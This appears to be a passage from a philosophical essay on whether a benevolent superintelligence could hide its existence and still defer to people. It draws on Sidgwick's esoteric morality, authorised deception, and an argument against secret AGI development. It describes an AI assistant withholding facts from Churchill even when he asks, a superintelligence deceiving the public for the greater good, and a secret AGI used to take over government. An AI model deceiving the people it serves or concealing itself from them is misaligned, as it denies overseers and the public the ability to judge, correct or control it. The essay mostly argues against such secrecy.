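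Expectations of help can also fade because people learn that it isn't coming. German savings banks had public guarantees until the state removed them. *The Impact of Public Guarantees on Bank Risk-Taking* finds that the yields investors demanded on these banks' bonds rose, relative to safer debt, right after the removal was announced. Once the guarantees had gone, the banks moved away from the kinds of debt most sensitive to risk. Neither change occurred in a comparison group of German banks that had never been guaranteed. This is encouraging for a defender of openness because it shows that the effects of an expected rescue can reverse quickly when people believe the rescuer has withdrawn. However, the state could convince people by changing the law, and a superintelligence has no law it could change to convince them.

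It could only build up a record. Suppose people think there is a 50% chance that the superintelligence will stay idle forever, and a 50% chance that it is the kind that steps in when it sees a good enough reason. If good enough reasons come up in one year out of ten, then after 20 quiet years the chance that it is the second kind is

(0.5 × 0.9²⁰) / (0.5 × 0.9²⁰ + 0.5) ≈ 11%

If occasions for intervention come up only once in a hundred years, 20 years without an intervention lower the estimated chance that the superintelligence would step in from 50% to just 45%. The everyday effects of knowing about it, such as neglected levees, would therefore fade with time, but the effects that concern rare disasters would barely change.

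An option can stay closed after people no longer hold the belief that closed it. If the region's programme for medical researchers shuts in year 10 and the public stops worrying in year 20, by then the teachers will have retired and somebody else will be using the laboratories. Applicants might return, but they would need to persuade the region to rebuild the programme. None of these studies ran long enough to show whether this happens.

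### What does not transfer to a superintelligence

In all three main studies, people had seen the institution, or one like it, do something similar before. The ECB had bought government bonds under an earlier programme, German regulators had saved banks, and the NSA was collecting data on the day the story broke. People who heard about these powers were estimating how an institution with a history would behave. A superintelligence that had been idle since it started would have no history, so people might base their estimates on films and novels instead. This could make the knowledge effect stronger or weaker than in the human cases, and would make the effect harder to predict.

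Each of the human powers was also narrow. The ECB could lower a government's cost of borrowing but could not write its laws. A superintelligence could in principle affect every decision, so people's small reactions in many areas might add up and interact. For example, if fewer people study medicine, vaccines arrive more slowly, which gives everybody more reason to hope the superintelligence will help.

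Financial evidence probably exaggerates how quickly the knowledge effect would appear. A bond trader who heard Draghi speak could sell within an hour and buy again the next day, but people choose a career only once or twice in their lives. The evidence may also understate how long the effect would last, since a doctor can't undo a choice of career as easily as a trader can undo a trade.

The choice of cases probably makes unused power look more important than it is. Economists studied the OMT programme because bond markets had moved dramatically, and Penney chose terrorism articles because people seemed most likely to avoid them. Many institutions have powers that they never use and that people rarely think about, but researchers rarely study cases in which nothing noticeable changed.

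The strongest reason for caution is that the three main effects all depend on people believing that the power is in use or would be used. None of these studies shows how people respond to a power they are sure will never act. The only evidence on that is much weaker and comes from cases like Lee's, where the machine's mere ability to do the work is what matters.

### What would show that the knowledge effect is small

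The most direct test would take students who have not yet chosen a career, give a random half of them good evidence that a superintelligence is coming, and see what they go on to study. In the invented region, public knowledge cut the share entering medical research from 30% to 18%. An effect of that size would be easy to find if it existed. A common rule of thumb says that each group needs about

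*n* = 16*p*(1 − *p*) / *δ*²

people, where *p* is the average share making the choice and *δ* is the difference to be detected. This gives the experimenter an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual standard of significance. For a fall from 30% to 18%, *n* is about 200.

That assumes the evidence convinces everyone who reads it. If it changes the mind of only one student in ten, the share entering research falls by only 1.2 points, and each group needs about 23,000 students. An experiment with 1,000 students that found no effect would therefore be very weak evidence about a world in which everybody knew. For a null result to be informative, the experimenters would have to report how much they had changed people's beliefs as well as what people did afterwards.

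Even a perfect experiment of this kind would miss part of the effect. The young woman lost her training programme because other people turned away from it, and an experiment on scattered individuals wouldn't change how the people around them behave. To measure the loss of options, researchers would have to inform some whole towns and not others, then count the courses, clubs and levees that survived in each. News of a real superintelligence would reach every town at once, leaving none for comparison. Penney could find no true control group for the NSA disclosures for the same reason.

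It would be easier to measure how much slack existing options have. The region's programme had 300 applicants and needed 200, so it could survive a fall of up to a third. A drop of 11%, the extra fall that Penney attributes to surveillance, would leave 267 applicants, and a drop of 24%, the largest of the three differences, would leave 228. On these figures, the knowledge effect changes what some people choose but does not remove the young woman's option. If most courses, public services and professions have that much slack, a defender of the never-existed baseline has less to worry about than the invented region suggests. But if many are close to their minimum, as village schools and small orchestras often are, a fall of a tenth would close some of them.

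If somebody announces a superintelligence, people's behaviour afterwards could provide more evidence. The third step of the argument would look weak if applications to medical schools, spending on flood defences and private saving all stayed near their earlier trends for ten years after the announcement. Those trends would have to start before people began to expect a superintelligence, because their behaviour could have changed before the announcement.

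## Can one defer to people whose beliefs one manages?

Ten years of medical school applications could show how strongly people react to a superintelligence, but not whether it is entitled to prevent those reactions by controlling what people believe. A hidden superintelligence controls beliefs by keeping its existence secret. One that people know about could do so by secretly paying for the region's research subsidy, so that nobody becomes suspicious of the money. Both policies aim to leave people's lives to their own judgement, but they work only while people are mistaken about something important.

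### The argument that deception defeats deference

The objection to both policies has three premises:

1. To defer to people about something is to let their own judgement settle it.
2. The existence of a superintelligence is relevant to nearly every long-term plan.
3. Whoever withholds a relevant fact decides what people's judgement will be about.

If all three are true, a superintelligence that hides does not defer to people about their long-term plans. People still make the plans, but the superintelligence has chosen what they believe about the world they are planning for.

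In a story that may not be true, Winston Churchill knows from decoded messages that the enemy will bomb Coventry, but he doesn't warn the city because a warning would reveal that he can read the messages. *Information Hiding* (Hunter, 2016) adds a digital assistant that knows Churchill's mother is visiting Coventry and keeps this from him in case emotion leads him to the wrong decision. Hunter thinks the assistant acts correctly by utilitarian standards, even if Churchill asks about his mother's plans. That may be right, but the assistant isn't deferring to Churchill, because even though he still makes the decision, it has decided that his mother should not be one of his reasons.

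The first premise is hard to deny, but "their own judgement" is ambiguous. If it means whatever people actually decide, then a swindler defers to his victims, since they decide to hand over their money. If it means what people would decide if they knew everything, then a superintelligence could ignore what they say and act on its own estimate of what they would decide. A reasonable middle position is that deferring to people means accepting their actual judgement without having tampered with the facts they judge by.

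Courts seem to be a counterexample. A judge may keep a defendant's earlier convictions from the jury and still accept its verdict. But the rules of evidence are public, so jurors can know that they may not hear everything. Lawyers on both sides can argue about what to leave out, and a higher court can review the judge's decision. None of this would be true of a superintelligence that decided by itself to hide. Jurors also decide somebody else's case, whereas people who don't know about a superintelligence are making decisions about their own lives.

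The second premise is too strong. If the superintelligence will stay hidden and idle forever, telling a doctor about it would not change what her plans achieve. Knowing about it might change how she feels about them, as it would for the mathematician whose question a machine could settle at once.

The secret may also come out. In the earlier example with 20 insiders, there is about a 55% chance of this during a 40-year career. A student choosing medicine would then be more likely than not to end up working in a world where people know about the superintelligence, without having been able to prepare for it.

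The premise is most convincing when the decision is about the superintelligence itself. People could leave it idle, ask it for help, put it under the control of a court or try to dismantle it. If they have never heard of it, they cannot choose among these options, and somebody else chooses for them for as long as it stays secret. They would not face this decision in the never-existed baseline, but the superintelligence is supposed to defer to people in the world they live in.

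### Whether ignorance makes a choice less one's own

The third premise needs care because everyone is ignorant of most of the facts that affect their plans. Suppose a woman buys a house in a quiet village, and a year later the government decides to build a motorway beside it. She was unlucky, but the choice was hers. Now suppose the government had already decided when she bought the house, and the seller knew and hid the plans from her. She would say he tricked her into buying it. She was equally ignorant in both cases, so ignorance alone does not make a choice less one's own; it matters who kept her ignorant and why.

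Unlike the seller, who wanted a particular result, a superintelligence that hides to preserve the baseline wants people to choose as they would have without it. A closer comparison is with parents who win five million pounds when their daughter is twelve. They say nothing until she is thirty, because they want her to choose a career as if they had never won. She becomes an accountant because the work is secure. When she finds out about the money, she tells them she would have become a sculptor if she had known.

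The parents never pushed her towards accountancy, and they let her judge which career suited her, given what she knew. But they did not let her judge how much the money should matter to her. They preserved the options she would have had in a poorer family by closing off options she really had. Concealing a superintelligence would do the same on a larger scale. People would still make most of their own decisions, but somebody else would have decided how much the superintelligence should matter to them.

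How the parents keep the secret also matters. Hunter distinguishes passive hiding, in which an agent doesn't volunteer information, from active hiding, in which it refuses a request for it. He also separates weak hiding, which makes information hard to find, from strong hiding, which makes it practically impossible to find. The daughter could still find out if her parents merely leave the bank statements in a drawer, but they take away that chance if she asks whether they are rich and they show her forged statements. A superintelligence that must keep a whole population unaware of it would eventually need hiding that is both active and strong, which leaves people the least room for their own judgement.

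A secret subsidy is less objectionable from the student's point of view. She may not know who pays for her scholarship, but the money is real and she can judge the offer by its terms. The secrecy does more damage to public decisions. If parliament sees 300 people entering medical research, as many as before the news of the superintelligence, it may conclude that the news did no harm. It could then vote against any action to protect research, based on evidence that the superintelligence had produced. An open subsidy works less well, but parliament can at least refuse the money.

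### The defence of secrecy

The best-known defence of secret morality comes from the nineteenth-century utilitarian Henry Sidgwick, in a passage that Pomona College's *Utilitarianism as an esoteric doctrine* reproduces. Sidgwick thought the right action is the one that does most for general happiness. Publicity can change how much good an action does, so he concluded that an action that would be wrong if done openly can be right if done in secret. He also thought it may be right to teach one group what it would be wrong to teach another. Philosophers call this esoteric morality. Sidgwick recognised that most people would reject the idea and thought their rejection useful, so he added that the doctrine "should itself be kept esoteric".

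Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer defend Sidgwick in their 2010 paper *Secrecy in consequentialism* and illustrate his claims with several cases. In one, a soldier with two small children deserts, and the penalty is life imprisonment. Only one or two people know, and the general trusts them. The general gives the soldier duties behind the front line, has the records destroyed and orders everyone to keep quiet. If nobody else finds out, the children keep their father and the army is no weaker, but the army would fight less well if it learned that fathers of small children could desert without punishment.

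De Lazari-Radek and Singer's hardest case is a surgeon who could kill one patient during an operation and use his organs to save four others. They accept that killing him would be right if it were certain to stay secret and the surgeon would never be tempted to do it again in riskier circumstances. No real surgeon can be certain of either, so they think it is probably better to tell doctors, even in private, that they should never consider killing a patient who wants to live.

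A superintelligence could use the general's reasoning. If people would close training programmes and leave towns without levees because they knew about the superintelligence, and would lose little by not knowing, secrecy might do more good than openness. Anyone who judges actions by their consequences has to take this argument seriously.

But this is not an argument about deference. The general hides what he has done because he thinks he knows better than the army's rules what should happen to this soldier. A superintelligence that hid for the same kind of reason would put its own judgement of what is good for people ahead of theirs. It would also have little reason to use the never-existed baseline, because if it may deceive people whenever this produces better results, it may as well give them whichever options produce the best results.

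De Lazari-Radek and Singer themselves think that openness is usually better. A society works better if its members share a moral code and can trust one another to follow it. People cannot criticise a policy that is kept secret from them. Elites find it easy to justify their own privileges, and children can hardly learn a morality that their teachers have to keep secret. People may also simply want the truth. You may want your friends' honest opinion of your work, but they praise it falsely to spare your feelings. If a life goes better when a person's preferences are satisfied, this makes your life worse even if you never find out. Many people would presumably want to know about a superintelligence, so hiding it would be against their interests in the same way.

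Defending secrecy in public also gives people a reason to doubt what the defender says. In *Singer and the Noble Lie*, the economist Bryan Caplan asks why Singer, who once argued that people should give away far more, settled on recommending about 10% of income. Caplan suspects that Singer conceals what utilitarianism really requires because the truth would put people off, and he takes the 2010 paper as strong confirmation. Whether or not he is right about Singer, people would have the same reason to doubt a superintelligence known to accept Sidgwick's doctrine. They could not take its promise to stay idle at face value, because it might think that a false promise would do more good.

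### Whether the policy could be public

In *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795), Kant argued that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if announcing the principle behind it would defeat its purpose. "I will tell people that there is no superintelligence so that they live as if there were none" clearly fails this test. But Kant's explanation was that such a plan needs secrecy because everyone would resist its injustice. A surprise party also needs secrecy, although the guest of honour would probably not object to it. Concealing a superintelligence could be similar if people would approve of it on reflection, but it is difficult to know whether they would without asking them.

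The political philosopher John Rawls's publicity condition requires that people be able to know and accept the principles that govern them. In *Publicity in morality* (2010), the philosopher Brad Hooker describes publicity more generally as a requirement that moral rules be suitable for teaching, guiding people's behaviour and reactions, and justifying that behaviour to others. A public rule can still permit particular secrets. Voters can know that the police use undercover officers without knowing who the officers are. Similarly, a parliament could openly pass a law requiring anyone who builds a benevolent superintelligence to hide it.

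Such a law might satisfy Rawls, but it would make the never-existed baseline harder to preserve. Once people knew the rule, seeing no sign of a superintelligence would no longer reassure them, and some students would hesitate over medical training because a hidden one might exist. Keeping the rule secret would prevent these reactions, but people cannot accept a rule they don't know about.

De Lazari-Radek and Singer reject the publicity condition as a definition of morality. They argue that whether an act can be right only if it stays secret is a real moral question, and that a definition should not rule out one of the answers. This seems fair, but deference is a narrower idea than morality. One can think it is sometimes right to hide something from people without thinking that doing so defers to them.

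Bernard Williams called Sidgwick's view "Government House utilitarianism", comparing it to colonial rule. In de Lazari-Radek and Singer's description, colonial administrators consult one another and the imperial government about how best to govern the local people, but don't consult the local people themselves. They tend to persuade themselves that whatever suits the empire is best for everyone. A benevolent superintelligence might not have this bias, but its builders might, since secrecy could also protect their profits. Even an unbiased superintelligence that correctly predicted everybody's objections would still decide for itself how much those objections mattered.

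Hooker also objects to what Sidgwick's defenders say about blame. In a later book, de Lazari-Radek and Singer argue that if someone rightly breaks a good rule in secret and is found out, the public ought, at least in some cases, to react with hostility, because otherwise people would stop believing in the rule. In *Wrongness, Evolutionary Debunking, Public Rules*, Hooker (2016) replies that people normally think blame is deserved only for doing wrong. On de Lazari-Radek and Singer's view, a superintelligence could be right to hide from people, and they could be right to condemn it when they found out. It could even want them to condemn it while privately believing they were mistaken.

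One case in the dispute closely resembles that of a superintelligence. A genius lives among a million people who can follow only very simple rules. Hooker originally thought that the genius should follow these rules too, unless doing so would lead to disaster. De Lazari-Radek and Singer imagine the genius as a soldier in a platoon that has learned never to abandon its post without orders. He sees that resistance is hopeless and escapes. When a television crew asks why he left, telling the truth would undermine a rule on which the country's defence depends, so he may have to lie to prevent a disaster. Hooker's exception for disasters would therefore permit some of the deception that he condemns.

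By 2016 Hooker accepted that the question is "very different" for an agent far more intelligent than everyone else, and said that theories like his were meant for people of roughly similar intelligence. This leaves a gap where a superintelligence would need guidance, but the gap may not justify secrecy. An accountant can use methods his client could never follow, and the client can still know that he is using them and dismiss him. A superintelligence might likewise need more complicated rules than people do without needing to hide from people.

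### Agreeing to be deceived

A defender of secrecy could avoid most of these objections by asking people's permission first. Researchers sometimes have to mislead the people they study. To measure the placebo effect, for example, they might give volunteers an inactive cream and say that it relieves pain. The bioethicists David Wendler and Franklin Miller have argued for "authorised deception", in which researchers tell volunteers before the study that its description is deliberately inaccurate in some respects, and that they will explain the inaccuracies afterwards. An ethics committee can check that the deception does not hide risks that would matter to the volunteers. Anyone who dislikes these terms can refuse to take part.

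A volunteer who agrees to this is still wrong about the cream, but he has decided for himself whether to let the researchers mislead him. They defer to him on that decision, even though they don't tell him everything. If a population agreed to have a superintelligence hidden from it, the superintelligence could perhaps defer to people in the same way.

The first difficulty is that people would remember agreeing. A volunteer who knows that something in the study is false can still respond naturally, because he doesn't know what it is. If people had voted to let someone hide a superintelligence from them, they would know what the secret might be. The vote would therefore have the same effect as the law that requires hiding.

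A vaguer question would reveal less, but people would also be agreeing to less. They could authorise a council to hide any discovery it thought would disrupt their lives, and the question need not mention superintelligence. A voter who had a new weapon in mind could then reasonably say that she never agreed to let anyone hide a machine more intelligent than all of humanity.

Alternatively, people could vote for concealment and then have the superintelligence erase their memory of the vote. It would also have to alter libraries, newspapers and personal diaries. Someone would need to remember the agreement to carry it out, and if only the builders and the superintelligence remembered, nobody else could check that they were keeping to it. If the secret came out, people would have no reason to believe they had agreed, because a record of the vote would look just like a forgery by the builders.

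People could not decide separately either. A volunteer who refuses authorised deception can leave the study, which continues without him. But if 99.9% of the world's population agreed to have a superintelligence hidden from them, about 8 million people would still have refused. Keeping the secret would mean deceiving them without their consent, because telling them would end it. A majority vote might be enough for a tax, because people who voted against it can see what they are paying and campaign to abolish it, but they cannot campaign against a secret they don't know exists.

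People born after the vote would be in the same position. People also live under constitutions they never agreed to, but they can read, debate and amend them. After a century, everyone who had voted for concealment would be dead, and if the agreement were still secret, nobody living under it could ask to end it.

Governments could let people withdraw by asking them every ten years, whether or not a superintelligence existed, "If somebody had built a superintelligence, would you want to know?" The vote would not reveal whether anyone had. If most people answered yes, anyone hiding one would have to announce it. This would give new generations a say without telling them the secret first.

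The public would still have to trust the builders to obey the result. Suppose people put the chance that a superintelligence exists at 30% and vote to be told, but no announcement follows. If they think that builders would obey with 80% probability, and they have no other way to find out, their estimate should fall to

(0.3 × 0.2) / (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 1) ≈ 7.9%

They cannot tell whether the remaining 7.9% is only a possibility or a real machine whose builders ignored the vote. Each vote would also remind them that there might be something to hide.

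Someone at risk of Huntington's disease, an inherited and fatal brain disorder, can decide not to take the test that would tell her whether she will develop it. She can still run her own life, because she knows which question she is leaving unanswered and can change her mind at any time. But she also knows the disease exists, and may think about it when she decides whether to have children. Regular votes on whether to be told about a superintelligence could bring a population closer to her position, but people who knowingly agreed not to be told would not have the options of people who had never thought of the possibility.

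If a superintelligence skipped a vote because it predicted that people would agree, it would be substituting its own judgement for their consent, however accurate the prediction was. Doctors also rely on a prediction when they operate on an unconscious patient who would want the operation, but they do so because she can't answer, and they tell her about it when she wakes up. Humanity can answer, so a superintelligence wouldn't have that reason to predict instead of asking.

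### When developers keep the secret

In practice the builders may decide whether to hide a superintelligence, for reasons unrelated to preserving anyone's options. In the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argues against letting them decide. He defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as a system at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. He guessed that companies at the time typically announced a new capability three to nine months after they first had it. He expected them to keep AGI secret for longer because they would fear public backlash, competitors and being shut down.

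Kokotajlo's main argument is about safety. If only a few teams knew about the system, a few dozen people would have to work out whether it could be trusted, and a similarly small group of executives and government officials would decide which warnings to take seriously. He thinks the most likely result is a superhuman system with the wrong goals, run by people who believe its goals are right. If the goals were right, the same small group would have unprecedented power and could use the system to take over the government.

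Kokotajlo used to think openness was dangerous because it would make companies race harder. He now thinks they will race about as hard anyway, and that foreign rivals will probably discover a secret project even if the public doesn't. In an earlier email that Willison (2024) reproduces, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever argued for becoming less open because, if safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything could help someone unscrupulous build the unsafe kind. That is a reason to hide how a system works, but deference requires only that people know it exists and what it can do. Under Kokotajlo's compromise, companies would publish what their best systems can do and why they consider them safe, and would give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access, but would keep the systems themselves out of terrorists' hands.

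A company can satisfy the safety argument without satisfying the deference argument, or the reverse. If it let ten thousand researchers examine its superintelligence and swore them all to secrecy, many more people would be looking for dangerous faults, but the public would still have no say. People could make plans knowing the superintelligence existed if the company announced it but let nobody examine it, though the system might be no safer. A short secret does less harm to career plans than a permanent one, but it may do as much harm to decisions about the superintelligence itself, because the builders could make the most important ones in the first few months.

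Kokotajlo compares a secret AGI project to the Manhattan Project, which hid from Congress partly because its leaders feared that Congress would cut off the money. The secrecy was therefore partly meant to keep Congress from making a decision it was entitled to make. Kokotajlo also lists questions that a secret AGI project would have to settle, including whether its systems should always be honest or should sometimes lie for the greater good. A few people would then decide for everyone else whether the superintelligence could deceive them.

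If a superintelligence is benevolent and idle, there is no need to worry about its goals, but the argument about deference still applies. The public could not assume that it was benevolent and idle, however, when deciding whether to let someone hide it. People would have to rely on the builders' opinion that it was benevolent, and if Kokotajlo is right, secrecy makes that opinion less reliable.
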